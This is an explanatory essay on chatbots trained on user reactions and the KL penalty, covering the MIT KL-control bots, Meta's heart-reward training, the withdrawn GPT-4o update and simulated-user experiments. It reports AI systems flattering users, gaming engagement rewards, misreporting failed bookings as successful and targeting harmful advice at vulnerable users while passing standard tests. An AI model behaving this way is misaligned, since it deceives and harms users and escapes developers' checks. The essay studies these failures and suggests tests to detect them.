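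Jiang and colleagues report that their method's estimates matched human ratings better than self-play scores did, for both flight booking and casual chat. They argue that self-play is unreliable because the simulated partner's errors accumulate as the conversation continues. Their method still needs a log that resembles the new bot's conversations, since the error in any such estimate grows quickly as the two become less similar. A KL penalty could help, but only if the bots in the log talk much like the prior.

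ENIGMA uses the rating from the end of each conversation as its reward. For the MIT group, the choice of reward would have mattered more than the choice of estimator. A perfectly accurate forecast would have favored the KL-control bots over the prior if it predicted human reward, but the prior if it predicted workers' ratings.

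## How the chatbots drifted into pleasantries, flattery and questions

Training on users' reactions went wrong in two ways. Batch Q, trained without a KL penalty, wrote garbled questions. The bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences, but were polite, cheerful and supportive whatever the user had said.

Jaques and colleagues print an exchange with a KL-control bot that opens with "hey, what's up?", the same greeting they gave Batch Q. The bot replies "i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best", which people normally say when leaving. The user writes "oh thank you that's very sweet of you", and the bot answers that it is "so excited to meet new people".

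Neither reply responds to what the user wrote. A sentiment detector would probably still score the user's thanks highly, so if this exchange went into the next training log, the misplaced farewell would count as a good reply.

### Counting polite and cheerful phrases

The researchers had not planned to measure politeness, but after training they noticed that the bots' language had become more polite, cheerful and supportive. So they wrote lists of phrases and had a program check each reply for those phrases. The 2019 preprint has three lists, and the 2020 paper adds a fourth for compliments.

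The polite list includes "please", "no worries" and "have a great day". The cheerful list is mostly single words and short expressions, such as "happy", "excited" and "really nice". The compliments include "you're the best" and "you are beautiful". The evidence for flattery is weaker than for the other three, because Jaques and colleagues don't mention compliments when they describe the change they noticed.

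The supportive list begins with "you're right" and goes on to "that's a good idea", "you'll be fine" and "it will get better". A bot can write any of these without knowing whether the user is right or whether things will get better. When later AI assistants agree with users regardless of the facts, researchers call it sycophancy.

Other supportive phrases include "I'm in the same boat" and "if you feel like you need to vent". They sound like Reddit users comforting one another, and the bots probably picked them up there, since their prior was trained on Reddit conversations. "I'm in the same boat" may sound kind, but it is false when a chatbot says it to a user.

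Phrase counts are a crude measure. "I'm sorry" counts as polite whether the user has lost a relative or asked about the weather, and "i'm not happy" contains the cheerful word "happy". The lists also overlap. "Have a great day" is on the polite list and contains "great", which is on the cheerful list, so a bot that picks up this one phrase can seem to have become both more polite and more cheerful.

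The researchers wrote the lists after noticing the change, so a high count can confirm their impression but can't reveal a change they missed. The counts are more useful for comparing bots trained on different rewards, since the same lists apply to all of them.

### What each reward produced

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* compares bots that were each trained on a single reward. The bot trained to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful, and the bot trained to make users write more became very polite. The bot trained to ask questions exploited its reward, which it could do however the user responded.

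The bots in the 2019 study learned to sound polite and cheerful indirectly, through users' reactions, since none of the seven rewards was for such wording. In the 2020 study, a tenth of the reward weight went to positive sentiment in the bot's own messages, so some of the bot's cheerfulness was by design.

The laughter reward may have produced kindness instead of jokes because a joke has to fit the conversation, and these small models struggled to stay on topic for more than a few exchanges. People also type "haha" to be friendly, as in "haha thanks" after a kind remark, and the laugh counter rewards that remark as much as a joke. Something similar could explain the polite bot, because people tend to return a courtesy and so write a few more words. The preprint's own explanation, offered only as a presumption, is that this manner drew positive feedback from users.

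### Why the penalty let pleasantries through

The drift depends first on which replies the prior already produces. Models trained on casual conversation often use pleasantries. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) describes a different chatbot, which was not trained on users' reactions. It was a recurrent network trained on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and then on PersonaChat, a collection of chats between strangers who had each received an invented personality. When a user said they were studying law, it answered "That sounds like a lot of fun!" When set to give its most generic replies, it answered "Sounds like you are a great person!"

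Users tend to answer pleasantries kindly, and the log contains many examples. If pleasantries made up 5 per cent of the 45,179 logged replies, there would be about 2,260 of them. A specific reply, such as a question about a user's exam next week, may appear only once. The Q-network would have plenty of evidence that pleasantries do fairly well and almost none that the specific reply does better. Taking the lowest of five estimates lowers the scores of rare replies more, because their estimates vary more from pass to pass. This precaution against overrating strange words therefore probably also favoured stock phrases.

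Finally, the KL penalty makes it cheap to use pleasantries more often. Suppose that they make up 5 per cent of the prior's replies at some point in a conversation, and that each earns 4 units of reward more than other replies. At c = 2, the closed-form best policy multiplies their odds by exp(4/2), or about 7.4. Their share becomes

0.05 × 7.4 / (0.05 × 7.4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.28

and the divergence from the prior is

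0.28 × ln(0.28/0.05) + 0.72 × ln(0.72/0.95) ≈ 0.28 nats.

(The two results are close only by coincidence.) At c = 2, the penalty for this divergence is 0.57 units of reward, while the average reward rises by 0.92 units, so the change gives a net gain.

A bot that always replied with a pleasantry would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for one that always wrote a piece of gibberish with a prior probability of one in a million. The table shows how often the best policy gives each kind of reply for three reward advantages, considering one kind at a time.

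| Reward advantage over other replies | Pleasantry (5% under the prior) | Gibberish (0.0001% under the prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 28% | 0.0007% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.015% |

Gibberish would need an advantage of nearly 26 to make up 28 per cent of the bot's output. The KL penalty therefore protects well against errors in the value of strange phrases but poorly against errors in the value of common ones. If the Q-network estimates a pleasantry's advantage at 10 when the true figure is 4, the bot will write hardly anything else.

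All these advantages are invented, and with one of only 0.4, nobody would notice the drift.

Stock phrases also add little to the KL penalty because divergence adds up over tokens. Once the bot has written "have a great", the prior already gives "day" a high probability, so nearly all of the penalty comes from starting the phrase.

A better prior might have prevented some of this drift. The prior's probabilities depend on the conversation so far, and a model that followed conversations well would give a farewell a very low probability after "what's up?", so the KL penalty for choosing it would be large. But people rated this prior only 2.43 out of 7 for how well its replies related to theirs, so it probably gave stock phrases a reasonable probability in many places where they didn't fit.

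### Warmer reactions to a worse bot

The clearest case is the bot that Jaques and colleagues rewarded only for positive sentiment in its own replies. Those replies scored higher on positive sentiment than those of both the prior and VHRED-EI, which had learned about emotion through extra layers during ordinary training. Users also expressed more positive sentiment when talking to it, although their sentiment wasn't part of its reward. This supports the idea that cheerful replies elicit cheerful answers.

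Of the eight single-reward bots in the 2020 study, this one had the highest human reward, 0.14, and the lowest total rating, 12.05 out of 35. Its total rating was 3.98 points below the prior's, with a margin of error of about 2.7. Its human reward was 0.18 standard deviations above the prior's, but that gain could be due to chance.

The separate scales show what people disliked. For bots trained with the full Way Off-Policy method, the table gives the differences between each bot's ratings and its prior's, each with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 to 0.75.

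| Reward and study | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot sentiment, 2020 | −0.75 | −0.63 | −2.17 | −0.55 | +0.12 |
| User laughter, 2019 | −1.15 | −0.78 | −2.33 | −1.09 | −0.25 |
| Combined reward, 2019 | −0.78 | −0.61 | −1.84 | −0.71 | +0.02 |
| Combined reward, 2020 | −0.67 | −1.10 | −1.75 | −0.53 | −0.68 |

In the first three rows, people found the trained bot about as empathetic as the prior but much less varied. A developer who asked users only whether the bot seemed caring would have missed the decline. The bot in the last row lost empathy as well, so a drift toward pleasantries doesn't always leave a bot seeming kind.

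The laughter bot also shows that a bot can drift without even gaining much reward. Its human reward was close to average both times, at −0.01 in 2019 and 0.01 in 2020. Cheerful replies did not make the new users react noticeably more warmly, even if they had gone with warmer reactions in the log.

Across the eight single-reward bots of 2020, the correlation between human reward and total rating is about −0.23, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few bots. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had found a correlation above 0.7, but they used a different score and bots not trained on such signals, so the comparison is loose. Still, one would expect the correlation to fall if training had raised the signals without raising quality.

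### Repetition in spite of a reward against it

Pleasantries also help to explain why the trained bots repeated themselves more than the prior, although the combined reward favoured low repetition. If each of a bot's six replies had a 5 per cent chance of being a pleasantry, about 3 per cent of conversations would contain two or more, but if the chance were 28 per cent, about 54 per cent would. A reader who saw only one reply at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

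The log probably contained few examples of users reacting to a repeated pleasantry. Its conversations came from many different bots, so a particular pleasantry may often have appeared just once in a conversation and received a friendly answer. A bot that learns online can learn from a user's reaction to the fifth "have a great day", but an offline bot has only the reactions in the log, most of which would be to the first.

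The bot's short memory made repetition harder to avoid. It could use only the last five utterances, which normally included just two of its own replies. The reward for low repetition covered the whole conversation, so the bot could lose points for repeating a phrase it could no longer see.

See and colleagues dealt with repetition while the bot was writing, without changing its training. As the program considered each possible next word w, it computed

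score(w) = ln p(w) + weight × f(w)

where f(w) is 1 if the word would complete a two-word sequence from one of the bot's earlier utterances, and 0 otherwise. With a negative weight, such words become less likely. The formula resembles KL-control's r/c + ln p, but it contains no estimate of future reward that could go wrong, and the program can check everything the bot has written.

Before this change, about 47 per cent of the bot's two-word sequences had already appeared in its earlier utterances, compared with about 5 per cent for people. Controlling repetition cut the figure to below 1 per cent. People's enjoyment of the chat rose from 2.29 to 2.82 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.04 for chats with human partners. See and colleagues concluded that repetition was by far the biggest limit on the quality of such bots. Increased repetition is therefore a plausible reason for much of the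 MIT bots' decline, although those bots used a different model.

A bot that repeats itself less can still be bland. See and colleagues also used the formula to favour rare words and showed people pairs of conversations. In 76 per cent of comparisons, people found a moderately more specific bot more interesting than one with only the repetition control, most often because it gave more information. The MIT group had not found this benefit when it checked against upvotes on single replies.

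### How many questions people want

The MIT group's question reward was highest for a bot that asked a question in every reply. See and colleagues first tried to control questions in a similar way, by giving extra weight to question words and the question mark. At high weights, their bot produced replies like "What???????" and "Who? When? How?", so they stopped using the method for questions.

They switched to conditional training. Each training example came with a number from 0 to 10, and 70 per cent of the examples marked 7, for instance, contained a question. The model learned to link the number to how often it should ask questions. A developer could then set a rate for the whole conversation and let the model decide when a question fitted.

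More than 100 people talked to each version for six turns. They enjoyed the chat most, at 2.99 out of 4, when about 66 per cent of the bot's utterances contained a question. The rating was 2.82 when 50 per cent did and 2.74 when 99.5 per cent did. The version people considered the best listener asked questions in 49 per cent of its utterances, while human partners did so in 29 per cent of theirs.

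So a reward for questions makes sense, at least for a bot that asks too few, but it keeps rewarding more questions after people have stopped enjoying them. A reward for staying close to a target rate would avoid this, but the right target depends on the setting. People in PersonaChat are told to get to know each other, and See and colleagues warn that constant questions may be less welcome in ordinary conversation.

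Users may not complain about too many questions, so a developer who waited for complaints would probably underestimate the problem. Only 11.9 per cent of those who talked to the bot with the 99.5 per cent rate said it had asked about them too much, although on average people enjoyed it less than the other bots.

In 2020, the MIT group's own question bot received the highest relatedness rating of the eight single-reward bots (2.65, slightly above the prior's) but the lowest empathy rating (2.70). Questions like "what do you mean?" fit almost any message, which could explain why people found the bot relevant but not caring.

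### When politeness is the goal

Jaques and colleagues argue that a company may want this cheerful, polite manner even if it lowers the bot's ratings somewhat. Their sentiment bot shows that reinforcement learning can make a bot more positive.

*CheerBots* (2021) describes chatbots trained to make the user's next message more positive than the last, for uses such as customer support and company at home. In its evaluation, they outperformed the baseline chatbots on both human ratings and automatic measures, so trying to cheer users up doesn't have to make a bot worse. Because the reward is for a change in the user's mood, the bot doesn't automatically score highly when the user is already happy. The paper also warns that someone could reverse the reward and train a bot to make people angry, sad or anxious.

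*Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (2018) takes more account of the situation. It rewards one of its models according to a classifier's rating of how polite each reply is. But many messages don't naturally call for a polite answer, so the model is trained to make each reply as polite *and* natural as it can, without having to reach a fixed politeness score.

It is fair to judge the MIT bots by this standard too. "I'm so sorry" is a good answer to someone whose grandfather has died. But when a user asks "what's up?" and a bot wishes them a great day, the user still has no answer, so the politeness is no use even to a company that wants a polite chatbot.

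### Checking a chatbot for this kind of drift

A developer who trains a chatbot on users' reactions can look for the same problem with a few tests.

1. Have new users rate the pretrained model alongside the trained bots, without telling them which is which. If Jaques and colleagues had compared their bots only with Batch Q and DBCQ, the KL-control bots would have looked like a success.

2. Count phrases that the rewards don't directly target, in replies from both the trained bot and the prior to the same messages. It is better to have a program list the phrases whose frequency rose most than to write the list by hand after reading the replies. A rise from 5 to 28 per cent would show up clearly in a hundred replies from each, even though the divergence is only 0.28 nats.

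3. Send the bot messages that need different answers, such as good news, a bereavement and a factual question. If many of the replies would fit any of the three, the bot is probably relying on pleasantries.

4. Record users' reactions and their ratings separately, at several points during training, in conversations long enough for repetition to show. If users laugh more or sound happier while their ratings fall, further training on the same reward is likely to make the bot worse.

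## Whether larger chatbots trained on user reactions drift in the same way

The chatbots that drifted into pleasantries had fewer than 100 million parameters and often lost track of what the user had written. A larger model might have drawn laughter and thanks by holding better conversations. Developers have since used hearts, thumbs-up clicks and conversation length to train or steer much larger models, some with 900 times as many parameters. These models write far better English, but most still shifted toward the kinds of reply that tended to raise the signal being used. Because different kinds of reply raise different signals, the models didn't all become polite as the early bots did.

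### Heart reactions at Meta

The closest parallel comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the heart emojis that users leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They call the heart an implicit signal, but a user has to press and hold a message and then pick the emoji, so a heart is a deliberate response, closer to the manual votes on neural.chat than to laughter.

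Users gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, but Meta had enough traffic to collect 100,000 hearts for training. The team also chose the heart because its meaning is clear and because users who gave more hearts were more likely to come back. When the share of replies a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. People who like a chatbot from the start probably give more hearts and also return more often, so this doesn't show that earning a heart makes users return.

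The MIT group's formulas for laughter and user sentiment could score a reply only after the user had answered it. Han and colleagues instead trained a second model, with 8 billion parameters, to predict from the conversation whether a reply would get a heart. This *reward model* can score replies that no user has seen. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

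During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, while a KL penalty limited its drift from the starting model. Two other reward models, based on the judgements of trained annotators, scored helpfulness and safety. The team kept the weights on these two models at 0.7 and 0.3 and changed only the weight on hearts, which makes the effect of the hearts easy to see.

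| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million replies, so a 28 per cent rise is about 280 more hearts per million. The significance tests treat every prompt as if it came from a different person, but users who give one heart may well give several, so the true margins of error are probably wider. If they were twice as wide, the 28 per cent gain would still be statistically significant, but the 9.7 per cent gain (p = 0.034) would not.

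Han and colleagues' figures show a small loss in both helpfulness and safety, although they write that the model maintained both. They describe the drop in helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages mean little because this type of score has no natural zero and only the difference between two scores matters. If the scores follow the usual formula, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56 per cent of the time.

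Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. The chatbot also started ending conversations for no reason. When a user greeted one of the trained versions, it answered "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. The MIT group's KL-control bot had also answered a greeting with a farewell.

Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, since ending a reply with a question keeps the conversation going. In the worst cases, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye every time.

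The helpfulness reward didn't prevent this because the team gave each reward model its own set of prompts, so a premature goodbye apparently went unpenalised for helpfulness on the prompts used for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the same reply also scores well for helpfulness. The KL penalty also did little to prevent the behaviour, because "bye" is an ordinary word. Raising its use from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent of replies can add as little as 0.02 nats of divergence per reply.

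The team considered the moderate version a healthy balance and saw no repeated goodbyes in it, but its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. They found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

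### Thumbs-up clicks and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

It is less certain how much user feedback contributed to the best-known case of a chatbot becoming too agreeable. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

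OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of the signals the company uses to shape its models. It says that in this update OpenAI "focused too much on short-term feedback", and that this skewed the model toward replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It doesn't say that the clicks caused the problem.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), is more specific. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift.

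OpenAI names the clicks as a likely contributor, alongside other changes, but it gives no reward weights and describes no experiment that trained the model with and without the clicks. The Meta study is better evidence that a user signal can change a model's manner, because Meta varied only the weight on that signal.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results looked good, but training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks, so a good result on clicks couldn't show whether the replies had become better or just more agreeable. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the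 wrong decision.

This trial is also some evidence that people prefer a sycophantic assistant in the short term, or at least don't mind one. But these users were judging an update that included other changes, and OpenAI doesn't report whether those who saw more flattery came back more often. A proper experiment would vary only the flattery and follow people for weeks.

### Replies and longer conversations

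If hearts encourage a chatbot to say goodbye, a reward for keeping people talking should discourage goodbyes. Two experiments from 2023 tested such rewards on models that are now obsolete. In both, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies and a separate model picked the one most likely to earn the reward. The chatbot itself did not change, and neither experiment used reinforcement learning.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) worked with BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot with 3 billion parameters, and had 3.1 million of its replies from conversations with the public. The users were adults in the United States who visited a public website, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Unlike the paid workers on neural.chat, they could leave at any time.

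For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would receive that signal, then used the classifier to choose among 20 replies generated by the language model. DBCQ had failed with a similar method, but it used an unreliable Q-network to choose one word at a time, whereas the classifier chose among whole replies.

In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the chosen reply minus the percentage in which they preferred BlenderBot's ordinary reply. They made 200 comparisons for the 20-word signal and for the signals involving sentiment or joy, but 100 for each of the other three methods. For the remaining columns, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, labelled 200 replies per row. The researchers found that its labels matched their own more than 90 per cent of the time.

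| How the reply was chosen | Lead | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | – | 32.5% | 17% | 9% |
| Most probable candidate | +3 | 43% | 16% | 7% |
| User will reply | −1 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User will write 20 words or more | +12 | 46% | 17% | 12.5% |
| User will write 5 words or more | +5 | 56% | 19% | 9.5% |
| Same, with neutral or positive sentiment | +8.5 | 60% | 13% | 6% |
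| Same, with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 41% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Same, with joy | +9.5 | 49% | 8.5% | 6% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that signals related to length tend to make replies more controversial or unfriendly, possibly because a provoked user answers back. The evidence is weak because the largest increase in controversial replies, from 17 to 24.5 per cent, is within its margin of error of about 8 points, and the increases in unfriendly replies are smaller. The drop to 8.5 per cent with the joy signal is more convincing because it exceeds its margin of about 6.5 points.

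Every signal also led to more replies that sought information, mostly by asking questions. Part of this increase did not come from user reactions, because choosing the most probable candidate already raised the share of such replies from 32.5 to 43 per cent. The two signals with the highest shares, 56 and 60 per cent, also produced more off-topic questions. Pang and colleagues suggest that such questions could be a way to keep the user engaged.

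The joy signal is the best example here of a user reaction that helped without visible harm. Crowdworkers preferred the replies it chose, and fewer of those replies were controversial or unfriendly. However, the instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and *friendly*, which favours a signal for joy. The crowdworkers also saw one reply at a time, so they could not have noticed if a bot repeated the same cheerful message. The researchers did not test the chosen replies on new users, so we don't know whether those users would have reacted with more joy. They also point out that avoiding controversy could keep a bot from discussing serious matters such as injustice.

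The second experiment did use live users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes tests on Chai, an app where people chat with invented characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the developers had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversational text made its replies bland. This suggests that they, too, saw the prior as a source of filler. A reward model then picked the best of four candidate replies.

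One reward went to replies after which the user continued the conversation, and another to replies that the user accepted without pressing the button for a new one. The table compares the results of each reward over 30 days with those of using no reward model. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points.

| Reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
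|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Accept the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at improving retention. A developer who looked only at length would have chosen it over the reward for accepted replies, which brought back more users. Users ask for a new reply when they think the current one is bad, but they may continue a conversation for many reasons.

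Star ratings gave a similar result. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars out of four lengthened conversations by 8.7 per cent, but one that predicted whether it would get all four had no clear effect. Since 84 per cent of rated replies got four stars, the rare low ratings probably provided most of the information.

The Chai developers increased engagement but did not examine how the replies had changed, so their results don't show whether the chatbot drifted. Retention is also an ambiguous measure of benefit, because people return to things they enjoy and to things they can't easily stop using.

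Data from Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, are also a reason for caution about conversation length. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the 10% of users with the longest average conversations had fewer conversations. This could be partly a statistical effect, because one very long conversation raises the average more for a user who had only one or two than for a frequent user.

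### Romantic messages and long conversations

More recent evidence shows which messages a length reward might favour. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. They used a language model to label every message for 28 features, such as flattery, romantic interest or a claim by the chatbot to be conscious. Its labels matched the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time.

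After a message from either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages.

This doesn't show that romance prolonged the conversations. A lonely person may be more likely both to talk for hours and to become attached. Long conversations may also lead to romance. If people expressed affection only after 200 messages, all romantic messages would be in conversations longer than that, even if the romance had no effect on when anyone stopped.

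Counting only the messages that remain doesn't remove this problem, because Moore and colleagues controlled for a message's relative position in the conversation. Among messages at the same relative position, the number remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. For example, halfway through a conversation of 20 messages, 10 remain, and halfway through one of 1,000 messages, 500 remain. The result therefore mostly means that romantic messages occur in long conversations. The sample is also unusual, since everyone in it had reported harm. Moore and colleagues describe the result as a correlation.

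A reward model, however, doesn't distinguish correlation from cause. If a developer trained one on these logs to predict how much longer a conversation would last, it would probably give romantic replies a high score. A chatbot trained on that score would become more romantic, whether or not romance kept anyone talking. In the same way, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because people tend to give hearts when they leave. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for long conversations, so the romance in these logs isn't evidence of the effect of such a reward.

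### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to simulate users, which let them control the feedback and study its effects. They mainly trained Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. In each round, the simulated users gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made replies similar to the liked ones more probable and replies similar to the disliked ones less probable. The updated chatbot then had new conversations and received new feedback.

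The researchers designed four situations in which a bad reply could please the user:

- *Therapy*: the user wants encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- *Booking*: the chatbot's attempt to book a ticket fails, but the user can't see this.
- *Advice*: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and will be in a better mood after doing it.
- *Politics*: the user asks a question that reveals a strong opinion.

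Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, which presented them as gullible or dependent, and gave them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. The closed-form policy of KL-control helps to explain why so few users can have this effect, because it depends on the reward for each reply in a given conversation, regardless of how common that kind of conversation is. If the chatbot can tell two kinds of user apart and has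 enough examples of both, the majority's feedback does little to protect the minority.

The early bots could hardly have singled out particular users, because they saw only the last five utterances. They used their pleasantries on everyone, so a phrase count could detect the change. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2 per cent of users, a developer who reads a hundred replies will find about two bad ones. The harmful models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

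To reduce the harm, they also tried adding safety data to the training, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of it, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

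These experiments show that a chatbot can learn to find and exploit flawed feedback, but they can't show how common such feedback is, because the researchers gave the simulated users their weaknesses. The researchers also call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that at least a few real people reward validation or can't see when a chatbot has failed them, and that a few may be enough for a chatbot to learn this behavior. This is plausible for failed bookings, because no user can see what the chatbot did. A study of real users would be needed to know whether it is true in the therapy setting.

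### How close the parallel is

The MIT bots and Meta's chatbot drifted in a similar way. Both started from a model that already used friendly farewells. Users react warmly to farewells, so training reinforced them, and both bots began to use them where they made no sense. A learned reward model that reads ten turns of conversation should distinguish a fitting goodbye from a misplaced one better than a count of laughs does. But Meta's training data came from a chatbot that presumably seldom said goodbye to someone who had just arrived, so there were few examples of how users react when it does. The neural.chat log similarly had too few reactions to repeated pleasantries.

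Meta's problem was using hearts as a measure of a good reply, so predicting hearts more accurately would not have solved it. The reward model's average score rose by 18 and 33 per cent for the two trained versions, and actual hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 per cent, so the forecast was somewhat too high but in the right direction. It is harder to tell whether the MIT bots had the same problem, because the gain in users' reactions was small enough to be due to chance.

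Another difference is that the MIT group combined several rewards, none of which measured whether a reply was useful or true, while Meta and OpenAI also rewarded such qualities. Those rewards seem to have limited the drift as long as they had enough weight. Meta's aggressive version still said "bye" in fewer than 3 per cent of its replies, and OpenAI blames its failure on changes that together weakened its main reward.

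The parallel is weakest for the MIT group's most important result, that people who had talked to a trained bot rated it below its prior. None of the later studies repeats that comparison. Meta counted heart reactions, Pang and colleagues had people who weren't in the conversations compare single replies, and Williams and colleagues had no human users. On Chai, people came back more often to the chatbot with a reward model than to the one without. Larger chatbots can clearly pick up bad habits from user reactions, but people may still like them better overall.

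## How the KL penalty passed into RLHF

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained language models on people's judgements of the models' text and added a KL penalty to keep the text natural. They write that they do this "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019)". The 2017 paper is *Sequence Tutor*, on melodies and molecules, and the 2019 paper is the chatbot preprint. The formula is older than both papers and comes from control theory, where researchers used it for a different reason.

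### Paying to change the odds

Control theory studies how to steer systems, such as robots, that often behave partly at random. In 2007, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* described a system that moves from state to state with known probabilities unless a controller intervenes. The controller may change these probabilities freely, but it cannot make an impossible move possible. Its penalty is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones.

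Todorov compares this cost to a payment. Before each move, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, equal to the logarithm of the state's new probability divided by its old one. It then pays the price of the state the system moves to, or collects money if that price is negative.

Suppose that, without control, a robot at a fork turns left or right with equal probability, and the rest of the journey costs 0 on the left and 2 on the right. The best policy turns left 88 per cent of the time. Its control cost is 0.57 for each left turn and −1.43 for each right turn, which averages 0.33, the KL divergence in nats. The rest of the journey costs 0.24 on average, for a total of 0.57. Without control, the average cost would be 1.

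The best policy multiplies each original probability by exp(−future cost) and rescales the results to add up to 1. KL-control's best policy for a chatbot has the same form, with rewards in place of costs. Todorov chose the KL cost largely because it makes the mathematics easy. The controller can calculate the best probabilities directly instead of searching through possible actions, and replacing each cost v with exp(−v) makes the equation for future costs linear.

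Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, rewrote Todorov's problem for whole sequences of moves and called such problems "KL control problems". The controller minimises

KL(p‖q) + E[R]

where p is the controlled behaviour, q is the system's behaviour without control, and R is the total cost of the states it passes through. If R is a reward with its sign reversed, this is the chatbots' objective with c set to 1.

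In one of their examples, a program has to stack blocks. The uncontrolled process picks a location at random and either leaves its top block alone or moves it one place left or right. The cost R is lowest when all the blocks are in one stack. This prior describes which moves are allowed but not which are useful. A pretrained language model is a much more informative prior because it has learned from text what people tend to write.

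Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) developed the approach behind Ψ-learning in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, but in their method each new policy becomes the prior for the next update. They prove that no update raises the expected cost. The KL term limits how far each update moves the policy, but the policy can still change a lot over many updates.

In the "banana" example, the best policy under a fixed prior with c = 2 wrote "banana" 1.6 per cent of the time. If each new policy became the next prior, four updates at c = 2 would have the same effect as one at c = 0.5, and the bot would write "banana" 97.9 per cent of the time. Rawlik and colleagues assume that the reward is accurate, in which case this would be the right result. When the reward may be wrong, a fixed prior gives lasting protection against its errors.

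### Melodies and molecules

In *Sequence Tutor*, which began as a 2016 preprint, Jaques and colleagues trained a recurrent network on existing sequences, froze a copy of it as the prior, and penalised a second network for departing from that copy. They claim to be the first to use these control methods with deep networks, or to use them to improve a pretrained model.

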